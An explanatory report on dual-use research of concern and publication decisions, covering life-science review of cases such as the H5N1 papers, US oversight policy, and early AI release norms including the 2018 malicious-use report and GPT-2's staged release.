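# Dual-use research of concern and the publication of AI capabilities

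## What is dual-use research of concern, and what can be held back?

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a term from the life sciences for research whose results someone could misuse directly, with serious consequences. The dilemma is that the same knowledge can be useful to both attackers and defenders. A study of how a virus escapes a vaccine helps people design the next vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus worse. Scientists have to decide what to publish before they know who will read it. For two decades, life scientists have asked security experts to review some research beforehand, and have sometimes restricted what they published. AI researchers now face a similar decision about their papers and the many other things they can release.

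Would-be attackers do read published research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, recounts how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax program after reading Western biomedical books and journals. The case is good evidence that attackers read journals, but because the mass attack never happened, it is unclear how much the reading helped them. Authors also cannot take back what they release. Many participants in the workshop behind the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) stressed that once data or models are out, nobody can control who has them.

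### From dual use to DURC

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nearly everything useful fits this definition; the workshop's example was the 3D printer, which can make guns. The term also has narrower meanings. In European export rules, it covers goods with both civilian and military applications. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of researchers who work on language software, uses it for the malicious reuse of work created without harmful intent. That excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in a translation system.

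A rule for everything dual-use would cover most of science, so policy makers wanted a smaller class. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines life-science research as DURC if it "can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification", and if the misuse would pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment, military equipment or national security.

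An outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with the relevant expertise would give it more than a trivial probability, even if they are not confident it will happen. Outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count, which excludes the many projects whose only dangerous outcomes are of that kind.

"No, or only minor, modification" refers to how much further work would be needed before a result could cause harm. An older shorthand is "directly misapplied", and the US government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) retains the phrase "direct misapplication". A tested procedure for making a pathogen resist a drug is close to usable. A finding about how immune cells signal to each other falls outside the class, even though it might contribute to serious harm after years of further work by someone else. To judge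 how much work remains, reviewers ask how much expertise it would take to reproduce the research and how easily an outsider could get the equipment and reagents.

The harm must amount to a "significant threat", so a result that would help someone injure one person would normally not qualify. The judgment is based on "current understanding", which can change as experiments produce unexpected results, so the government wanted researchers to reassess projects while they were under way.

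Deciding whether a project is DURC still takes judgment, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a university group trains a biological AI model, which learns from biological data such as genomes or proteins in order to predict or design. This one predicts which changes to a respiratory virus's surface protein would let the virus escape the antibodies people already have. The group works entirely by computer (*in silico*) and handles no virus. Vaccine designers want the predictions so that they can prepare for the next variant. The project is life-science research, and virologists may well expect it to yield informative predictions. It is harder to judge whether those predictions could be misused with only "minor modification", because according to the National Academies workshop, turning computational results into a harmful agent still typically takes specialized knowledge, resources and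 a laboratory. Reviewers will classify the project as DURC if they consider those steps routine for a capable attacker, but not if they consider them the hard part.

The 2024 policy required oversight of federally funded DURC on listed pathogens and toxins that was likely to lead to one of nine listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. It also required oversight of work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It only encouraged institutions to review work on computational models that could directly enable the design of such agents. According to the National Academies, an executive order rescinded the policy on May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. Its successor, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), instead restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and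 does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. DURC is still a useful concept, but it no longer describes US rules.

### Information hazards

DURC is a class of research, while the related term "information hazard" applies to information itself. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The definition sets no minimum for the harm, so Bostrom's examples range from the genome of a lethal pathogen to spoilers. He also declined to estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Classifying something as an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider withholding it, but is not enough to decide whether to do so.

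Three of his types matter most for publication. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a genetic sequence or a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a suitably prepared reader can work out. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public, because an attacker has many options to search through and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.

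In the invented project, the list of predicted changes is a data hazard. The news that a model can predict immune escape at all is an idea hazard, and a press release about how alarming this is would add an attention hazard. Deleting the list from the paper removes the data hazard, but the idea hazard remains. Clumsy secrecy can make matters worse, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

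Atanda and colleagues combine the two concepts in the term "information hazard of concern", which they define as an information hazard that also meets the DURC threshold of being able to cause serious harm with little or no modification. They apply the term only to information, not to the materials and equipment that DURC also covers. They warn that a laboratory would need more than their procedure.

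### What an AI project can release

A biologist's decision about publication is usually about a manuscript, but an AI group has at least seven things it can release. The invented project has all of them.

| Output | In the invented project | What a recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The claim that a model can predict which changes escape antibodies | A reason to try, and some confidence that it will work |
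| The paper | The method and its measured accuracy | Enough explanation for a skilled group to attempt the same |
| Code | The programs that prepare the data and train the model | Months of saved engineering, but no trained model |
| Training data | Measurements of which past changes escaped which antibodies | Raw material for this model or a better one |
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | A working model to run and modify on any suitable machine |
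| Hosted access | A website where users submit a sequence and get predictions back | The predictions only, while the group can monitor use and end it |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | A report on what testers got the model to do when they tried to misuse it | Knowledge of what the model offers an attacker, and perhaps of how to ask for it |

The group can decide on each row separately. It could publish the paper and withhold the weights, or put the code online with data from a harmless virus in place of the real measurements. It could give hosted access to anyone who registers, and give the weights to ten vaccine laboratories under contract. It could publish the overall score from the dangerous-capability tests and send the worst individual outputs only to a government biosecurity office. It could even release the weights but withhold the idea, by presenting the model as a general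 tool for studying proteins and never mentioning immune escape. Something like this can also happen by accident. Several participants in the National Academies workshop worried about general-purpose models whose dangerous uses are not apparent to the people releasing them.

But the effect of withholding one item depends on what else is available. Anyone who has the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a close equivalent of the missing weights, so a group that withholds only the weights has mainly made the model more expensive to reproduce. Workshop participants made a similar point about computational biology in general, that a single output seldom poses a risk by itself and the danger tends to come from combining it with data and tools that are already available. The group has to consider everything in the table, and what other people have published, before it can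 judge what withholding one item would achieve.

### Four responses that people confuse

In arguments about dangerous research, "holding back" can mean not doing the work, consulting someone before release, delaying release, or limiting who has access. These options have different drawbacks and prevent different harms.

A group that decides not to do the research gives up all its benefits, including the defensive ones, and prevents misuse only if nobody else does the same research. Atanda and colleagues reserve this response for the highest level of risk. In their 2024 guidance, US officials similarly suggested that an agency consider refusing or ending funding when other measures could not adequately reduce the danger. AI researchers commonly take a milder approach and choose tasks that seem hard to abuse. This was the most frequent precaution against misuse (22.7%) in a 2022 survey by Kaffee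 and colleagues with 48 complete responses, although a larger share (31.8%) took no precaution.

Consulting a biosecurity expert doesn't commit a researcher to withholding anything, and the expert may advise publishing everything. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the committee behind the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had seemed to need a technical assessment of their risks, and that the journal rejected none of them because of risk. Researchers who think consultation means not publishing are likely to avoid it or seek it too late. US officials advised planning how to communicate results when a project begins, because fewer choices remain by the time of publication.

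Delay still gives everyone the result, but later. It makes sense when something useful will happen in the meantime, so the US guidance ties it to a clearly defined endpoint that the parties agree on, such as a condition that lowers the risk. The invented group might wait until vaccine makers have prepared for the variants that its model predicts. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale suggested to the National Academies that temporarily slowing access is an alternative to making dangerous information immediately available to everyone. Other participants replied that the effort should go into identifying and countering what is dangerous, and that other countries also fund and publish such research. Their objection is strongest when nobody builds a defense during the delay.

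Restricting the audience means sharing a result with some people now and withholding it from others, perhaps permanently. One form is managed access, which gives data, code or a model only to approved users. Another is removing the methods from a paper and sending them only to selected laboratories. Restricted material can still spread through recipients' colleagues, employers and computers. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that it is very hard to control information after handing it to a government, even on a "need-to-know" basis.

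A group can combine the four. In coordinated disclosure, for example, computer-security researchers routinely combine a restricted audience with a delay by telling those who can fix a vulnerability before they tell the public. The US guidance treats content, timing and distribution as separate choices for the same reason.

Atanda and colleagues propose a way to decide what to hold back. The researchers on a project score the likelihood and the consequence of misuse from 1 to 5. A grid turns the two scores into a recommendation, which the organization's leaders weigh along with the researchers' written answers. For a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, the recommendation is to proceed but publish without the methodology or sensitive datasets. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that such grids are weak, especially for rare catastrophes, because probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the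 same box even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold.

### What the security communities know

Each of these choices depends on a guess about attackers, and most AI researchers have little basis for making one. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, 46% thought about it often or always, and 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample was small, came mostly from Europe and North America, and predates ChatGPT, so the figures are only a rough sign of the problem and do not measure current attitudes. Biologists have not been much better prepared to make these guesses. Tim Stearns, then a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that relatively few practicing scientists have the background to assess DURC, and that words like "adversary" mean different things to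 people depending on how much they know about actual adversaries.

The people who have more of this knowledge belong to three security communities: the biosecurity, computer-security and national-security experts whom researchers consult about misuse.

Biosecurity experts know which steps between a design and an outbreak are hard. They can judge whether the invented model would give an attacker something they lack or only repeat what is in a virology textbook, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists for what it predicts. Much of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey, and someone who has never worked in a laboratory will probably misjudge it.

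Computer-security experts study how intruders respond to safeguards. An AI researcher tends to ask whether the website refuses a forbidden request, while a security expert will also ask whether one approved user could share a password with fifty others, whether a thief could copy the weights from the university's server, and who would notice. Security experts also have long experience judging whether a defender can fix a flaw before publication makes it widely known.

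National-security experts know something about who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do, and some of that knowledge is secret. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the National Academies that enthusiasm leads researchers to amplify the benefits of their work, while a lack of specific information about adversaries leads them to discount its risks. They thought this bias was less severe at laboratories like their own, where most researchers can see fuller details of potential threats. They were judging their own institution, but their explanation is plausible.

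The choice of experts for these reviews has begun to change along with what researchers release. The 2024 US guidance called for the agency panels that would have reviewed DURC proposals to include expertise in scientific research, biosafety, biosecurity and national security, and ethics. It allowed for "other relevant areas" but did not name computer security. Atanda and colleagues, who wanted a procedure that would also suit AI in biology, consulted RAND specialists in biology, AI, information security, risk analysis, security analysis and red teaming (attacking one's own side's plans or systems to find their weaknesses). The invented project needs the longer list of specialists because a virologist can judge the predictions but not whether the group's server will keep the weights from leaking.

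## How do the life sciences decide whether to publish dangerous results?

Biologists try to involve security experts before there is anything to publish. In the United States, the scientist proposing an experiment, a committee at their institution and the funding agency must all look for dangerous outcomes before the work begins. Journal editors come last and see whatever the earlier reviewers approved, missed or had no power to review. Editors can ask for outside advice but don't have to follow it, and they have almost never refused a paper because of its danger.

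### The Fink report and the advisory board

Early in 2001, researchers in Australia reported that they had made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Some scientists valued the study as a contribution to infectious disease research, while others thought terrorists could use it as a guide. That October, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. In 2003, the editors of major life-science journals agreed in a joint statement that they might occasionally have to change or refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. They admitted that they could not define such papers in advance.

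In 2004, a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which biologists call the Fink report. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon. According to a later National Academies account, the committee wanted research reviewed in its earliest stages, because researchers may discuss their work with colleagues and present it at meetings before they submit a manuscript. The committee also wanted some review at publication, when results spread furthest, but thought that scientists should run this review voluntarily.

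The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the board has 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and 15 federal agencies take part without a vote. The board coined the term "dual use research of concern" to separate a small set of worrying experiments from the rest of biology, almost all of which is dual-use. It has no legal authority to stop a publication, and can advise on specific papers only in narrow circumstances. The government was also slow to act on the board's general advice. The board proposed an oversight framework in 2007 and, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

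### From proposal to journal

To illustrate how the review chain works today, suppose the invented group with the antibody-escape model now wants to make some of the predicted viruses in a laboratory and test them. The US government's July 2026 rules mostly do not cover purely computational work, but they apply once someone proposes to build something designed on a computer.

The first reviewer is the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, she must attest in writing whether the work is "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. One of the seven is disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine, so this investigator cannot simply answer no. Federal agencies cannot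 fund work that meets the definition. Work that only might produce such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can go ahead after review.

Next, she and a committee at her university write a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. The committee has at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no stake in it. If an agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it remains permitted. For example, her group might put the altered surface protein on a harmless virus. The plan can also cover communication, including a warning to the journal before the manuscript arrives. Another university official certifies the application, under penalty of law.

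The funding agency then checks the investigator's answer and sends potential cases to a single independent body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include experts in cybersecurity, law enforcement and national security as well as biologists. This body should make its recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. These audits matter because a project that its own investigator has cleared may otherwise get little further scrutiny. Once the work is under way, the university committee reviews it at least annually. If the experiment turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop and report it within 24 hours.

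All this depends heavily on the first person in the chain, who is often the least prepared. Tim Stearns told the National Academies that few faculty in his highly regarded department knew of the advisory board's work, and that a biologist could reach a very high level with "essentially no engagement with this issue". Many of his colleagues thought the rules were for people working on obviously alarming problems.

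Journal editors are often no better placed to recognize dual-use research of concern (DURC). Michael Imperiale argued that editors and peer reviewers lack the training to do so, and that it is unfair to make journals screen for it. The National Academies found in 2017 that editors had no systematic way to get guidance from government experts. Carrie Wolinetz of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said that a worried researcher could email an NIH office, which might pass the manuscript to internal committees. In an extremely rare case, the committees' concerns might trigger a review by the advisory board. She doubted that such a rare situation justified a formal process.

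### The H5N1 papers

The hardest test of this system came in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding studied whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread among mammals. The virus seldom infects people, but it had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the advisory board had reviewed it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka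 had sent his to *Nature*.

The board reviewed both papers that autumn. It advised publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and NIH announced this advice on December 20. The advice was unanimous and non-binding, according to official statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government endorsed it and passed it to the authors and editors, and CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* confirms that both journals held the papers back.

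In January 2012 the board's members explained their reasoning in *Science*. They thought that misuse could cause a pandemic worse than that of 1918, and that the world could learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, as it needed to, without the details needed to repeat the experiments. They called their advice "unprecedented" in the life sciences. The weak point in their argument was that some of the details would also help laboratories that monitor bird flu know which mutations to look for. The government acknowledged this when it endorsed the redaction.

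The research also posed a diplomatic problem, because both teams had received virus samples through a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed to share such viruses and the benefits of studying them. WHO warned on December 30 that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. Redaction added to the problem, because a country that supplied viruses might be unable to read what researchers had learned from them.

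On January 20, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the most worrying H5N1 experiments, but the pause lasted about a year. At a WHO meeting in February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do. The participants, most of them virologists, favored publishing both papers in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked its board to review them again.

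The board met behind closed doors on March 29 and 30, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after further scientific corrections and without any additional information that would help someone build a highly lethal virus that spreads through the air between mammals. Some later accounts misreport the vote, and at least one mentions only a single dissenter.

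The two sides disagreed about both the risks and the benefits of publishing. The majority thought that Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would be little immediate use to an attacker. The minority thought that the altered viruses appeared about as pathogenic as the original strain, which is often deadly to people. The majority also cited new evidence from the field that knowing specific mutations could improve surveillance. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu in time anyway. The majority also worried that withholding the information would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

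The board reversed its advice after seeing new data and revised manuscripts, and it still considered both papers a dual-use concern, so the reversal does not prove that the first advice was wrong. But some of the decisive facts came from the authors, and a longer conversation with them in 2011 might have prevented months of confusion. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* describes a letter in which one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had merely "kicked the can down the road". He wrote that at the March meeting Fouchier had disclosed another mutation that made it significantly easier to produce a virus that spreads between mammals.

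Fouchier also had to apply for an export licence before *Science* could publish his paper, because Dutch export controls cover technical information as well as goods. The Dutch government granted the licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why nobody could share only the details

The advice to redact was based on the assumption that legitimate researchers would still get the full papers. In December 2011 US officials said they were working on a way to give secure access to people who needed the details for public health. By the following March no such system existed, and the NSABB described a "pressing need" for one but said it raised complex, often legal, questions. Without it, redaction would have kept the details from flu laboratories as well as from attackers.

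Choosing the recipients was difficult. The laboratories most likely to find a dangerous mutation were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, so the list would have included public institutions under many governments. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later told the National Academies that he saw no practical way to settle who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients and by what criteria, or how a university or public-health laboratory could keep the information confidential. In 2012 *Nature* decided as a general policy not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Campbell also objected that other researchers cannot properly check a result or build on it without the data and methods.

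US law made the middle course even harder. Under a Reagan-era directive, federally funded research is unrestricted unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it. Export controls exempt much research that scientists make public, but scientists who agree to restrict their results can lose the exemption. They may then need permission to send a foreign colleague details they could have published freely.

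Controlled access may still be possible despite these obstacles. Between the first advice and the reversal, US officials had only about three months to set up an institution that would have needed trusted staff, agreed criteria and legal backing in several countries. Imperiale and David Relman, another of the six dissenters, later proposed that scientific societies take charge of such information. The organizers of one 2025 study arranged tiered access to its sensitive parts.

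### The botulinum sequence

A smaller case in 2013 went more smoothly. Researchers at California's health department had found a new strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, and knew of no antidote to this strain's toxin. They published the discovery but left out the genetic information, which could have helped someone make the toxin. According to the National Academies, scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block it.

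The botulinum researchers had withheld one piece of information, and only because there was no treatment, so it was clear that a treatment would have to exist before they could release it. In the H5N1 case, neither side could name an event that would make Fouchier's methods safe. The botulinum researchers also made the decision themselves, without waiting for a government board and two journals to agree.

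The outcome can be used to argue for or against withholding results. Withholding the sequence gave others time to test the treatments, but the tests showed that the danger was smaller than the researchers had feared. Some people told the National Academies that scientists had learned the mousepox study was also less dangerous than feared only because it was public and people with many kinds of expertise could examine it. A group that withholds a result should therefore make sure someone is testing whether it is as dangerous as it looks.

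### How often journals refuse

The H5N1 papers are exceptional. Between 2005 and 2012 the advisory board reviewed only six manuscripts, and journals eventually published all of them.

| Received | Manuscripts | Board's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Two papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus | Publish, with more about the public-health benefits | *Science* and *Nature* published one each |
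| November 2005 | A comparison of smallpox virus genomes | Publish, with more context | *Science* published it |
| November 2011 | A test of an anthrax vaccine in guinea pigs | Correct scientific flaws, which would probably also remove the concern | *Vaccine* published it |
| November 2011 | The two H5N1 papers | Redact both; then, in 2012, publish Kawaoka's in full and Fouchier's after revision | *Nature* and *Science* published them after revision |

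*Science* did not make the changes the board had suggested to its paper on the 1918 influenza virus. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserve a thoughtful hearing but cannot order a journal to reject a paper because they find it "sensitive". He argued that the government should classify a paper if it was too dangerous to publish. Another dispute in 2005 never reached the board. A US health official objected to a paper with a mathematical model of a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* delayed publication. After meeting with officials, the Academy's council published the paper as originally accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

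Surveys also suggest that journals rarely review or refuse papers over dual-use risk. A 2011 survey by David Resnik and colleagues, as summarized by the National Academies, found that 7.7% of 155 responding journals had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed any dual-use research in the previous five years. Only 39% of the journals they approached replied. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors in 27 countries, 11 had experience with biosecurity review and none had ever refused a submission on those grounds, although about three-quarters agreed that editors have a responsibility to consider the risk. The American Society for Microbiology reported in 2017 that 0.04% of yearly submissions to nine of its journals mentioned an agent on the DURC list, and that the share rejected solely as DURC was 0%. *Nature* made six dual-use assessments in 2015 and 2016 and refused no papers.

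The zeros could mean, among other things, that dangerous manuscripts are very rare or that editors fail to recognize them. The figures can't settle this, because nobody collects data across journals on how many papers editors change or reject for security reasons. The figures also leave out researchers who never submit a worrying result or who remove the worrying part first. The zeros are good evidence that journals seldom block research, but only weak evidence that they received no papers they should have blocked.

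Incentives also favor publication. By the time a paper reaches an editor, the money is spent and the authors' careers may depend on the result, so they lose a great deal if the editor refuses it. A refusal may also achieve little if they have already presented the work at a conference, as Fouchier had. The Fink committee wanted early review for much the same reason.

### What a search of preprints found

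Authors can also bypass editors by posting a preprint, a version of a paper released before peer review. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026), itself a preprint, tried to measure how much potentially worrying material becomes public this way. It covered 52,713 papers posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and related technical and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers (4.5%). They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC, three covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and five, which the researchers devised, covered sensitive practical details. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average score on at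 least one criterion reached 3.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers: 114 on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a practical-detail criterion, with some overlap. All 1,000 papers already contained the keywords, so the 23.2% rate does not apply to the whole collection. If the model flagged the remaining keyword matches at the same rate, the flagged papers would make up about 1% of the collection.

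Even 1% may be too high an estimate of DURC. The instructions let the model give a 3 when an experiment's design merely implied a concern, and each paper had 17 chances to get one, one for each criterion. Sharma and colleagues did not have human experts check the scores on a large scale. When they gave the same 1,000 papers to a second model, its average score was 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1, so the number of flagged papers could depend heavily on the choice of model. Across GPT-4.1's three runs, none of the 17 criteria reached the usual threshold for reliable conclusions, 0.80 on a standard measure of agreement. The labels for several criteria also differ between the paper's tables, which makes results for individual categories hard to interpret.

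Two comparison groups of 500 papers each scored close to zero. One consisted of bioRxiv papers without the keywords, and the other came from a server mostly for other sciences. These scores show that the models can distinguish pathogen research from unrelated work, but not that they can distinguish dangerous pathogen research from ordinary pathogen research. The study could also miss dangerous papers because it did not examine full methods, supplements or code, which usually contain the most useful details.

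Sharma and colleagues say that a flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous and that they did not measure whether anyone could misuse it. Their results give a reasonable case for using software to choose which preprints a human expert should read, as they suggest for university biosafety committees. The results don't justify letting a model decide what to block.

### US policy since 2012

US officials have mostly responded to these problems by tightening oversight of research before it reaches publication. On March 29, 2012, as the advisory board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers, the government issued its first policy on DURC. It told federal agencies to identify any projects they funded that involved both one or more of 15 agents and toxins and one or more of seven kinds of experiment. When an agency found a risk, it had to work with the researchers on a plan to reduce it, which could cover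 how and where they would publish. A second policy in 2014 dealt with oversight by research institutions. That October, the White House also paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

The lists made the rules easy to apply, but critics told the National Academies that harmless work on a listed agent could trigger a review while a dangerous experiment on an unlisted one did not. The policies also applied only to institutions that received federal money. In 2017 the government added separate guidance on research that could create pathogens with pandemic potential. The 2024 policy was meant to combine the two systems.

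The 2024 policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 rules. The order also called for guidance to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. The guidance was also to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the government did not issue it until July 20, 2026.

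The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of agents in favor of a judgment about risk, and bans federal funding for work that earlier policies would have allowed under supervision. Institutions that take federal money must now also look for dangerous gain-of-function research that other funders support, and report it each year. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The US government only encourages similar oversight of private research at institutions with no federal money, and acknowledges that stopping all such work would take new legislation.

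The policy is much less strict with journals. It says that "publication outlets should consider establishing review procedures for potential DGOF research" (dangerous gain-of-function research). Editors who receive such a manuscript "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary peer review. Journals don't have to ask authors to identify covered work in their cover letters, but if one does, the authors must describe their precautions, the university committee's review and any limits on information set by the funding terms.

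Constitutional law may explain the mild wording. The National Academies concluded that the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict communication of research it did not fund, and gives it more, though not unlimited, power over research it did fund. The government can therefore attach conditions to a grant much more easily than it can tell an editor what to print. The new rules may reduce the number of dangerous results that federally funded scientists produce, but an editor who receives such a result from other scientists is in much the same position as *Science* and *Nature* were in 2011.

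Much will depend on how agencies interpret the policy, and its deadlines are confusing. It gives agencies 90 days (until October 18, 2026) to set up the independent review body, 120 days (until November 17) to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days (until January 16, 2027) to issue their own implementation guidance. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), mentions only the 90-day and 120-day deadlines and applies the second to agencies' guidance in general. NIH had not yet set its own detailed requirements when it published the notice, and said that projects it had flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would remain paused until it did.

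## How did AI researchers begin to hold work back?

AI researchers took up this question later than biologists did, and they had stronger habits of sharing. In the late 2010s they posted much of their new work online, often with the source code. When they kept something back, they usually did so to protect intellectual property or to stop a rival from publishing first.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

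Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons as well. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and the AI company OpenAI, and their work grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper. For instance, a criminal who writes convincing phishing emails by hand could automate the job and reach many more people.

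"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful use. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, and it should bring a wider range of experts into the discussion.

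Most of the practices that AI researchers could borrow came from computer security, including red teaming and coordinated disclosure. Security researchers also often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working attack. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers might do something similar through "pre-publication risk assessment", which means working out what would happen if a capability became widely available and then deciding how much to publish. They called this the norm in both biotechnology and computer security. That overstated the case for biology, where few journals had a written dual-use policy. They considered biology's argument over gain-of-function research a model of healthy debate about disclosure.

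"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described two ways to share a capability without publishing it. The first was "central access", now usually called hosted access, which lets the provider limit how fast customers use a model and forbid harmful uses in its terms. The second was to share sensitive work only with organizations that had good security and perhaps agreed to random inspections. The precedent for this second approach was the centers through which companies exchange information about cyberattacks.

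Brundage and colleagues treated openness as a matter of degree. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. Sharing less makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and legitimate applications.

Most of this was questions, many of them hard. When someone finds a flaw in an AI system, what is the equivalent of a software patch? Whom should the finder warn, and how long before publication? Can anyone confidently predict which capabilities are especially open to abuse? How would researchers come to adopt risk assessment without regulation, and was 2018 too early to ask them to?

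Brundage and colleagues also doubted that restricting code could work alone, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal what they wanted. Hosted access concentrates power in the companies that provide it, and some people at the workshop considered such concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues also warned that a company might cite misuse when it really wanted to protect itself from competitors. They asked anyone who adopted restrictions to explain the reasons publicly.

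### GPT-2, February to November 2019

A year later OpenAI, where three of the 26 authors worked, gave the field a case to debate by withholding a trained language model. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It mainly feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation such as fake news cheaper to produce, and make it easier to fill forums and social media with automated posts.

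OpenAI instead released a much smaller version, followed by larger ones over the next nine months. In a staged release like this, a developer puts out weaker versions first and watches for misuse before releasing stronger ones. The sizes below are the number of parameters, or weights, in each model.

| Date (2019) | Size of model | What else OpenAI released around then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post, but not the training data |
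| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' writing, and a basic tool for detecting it |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organizations |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) | The code, and a better detection tool |

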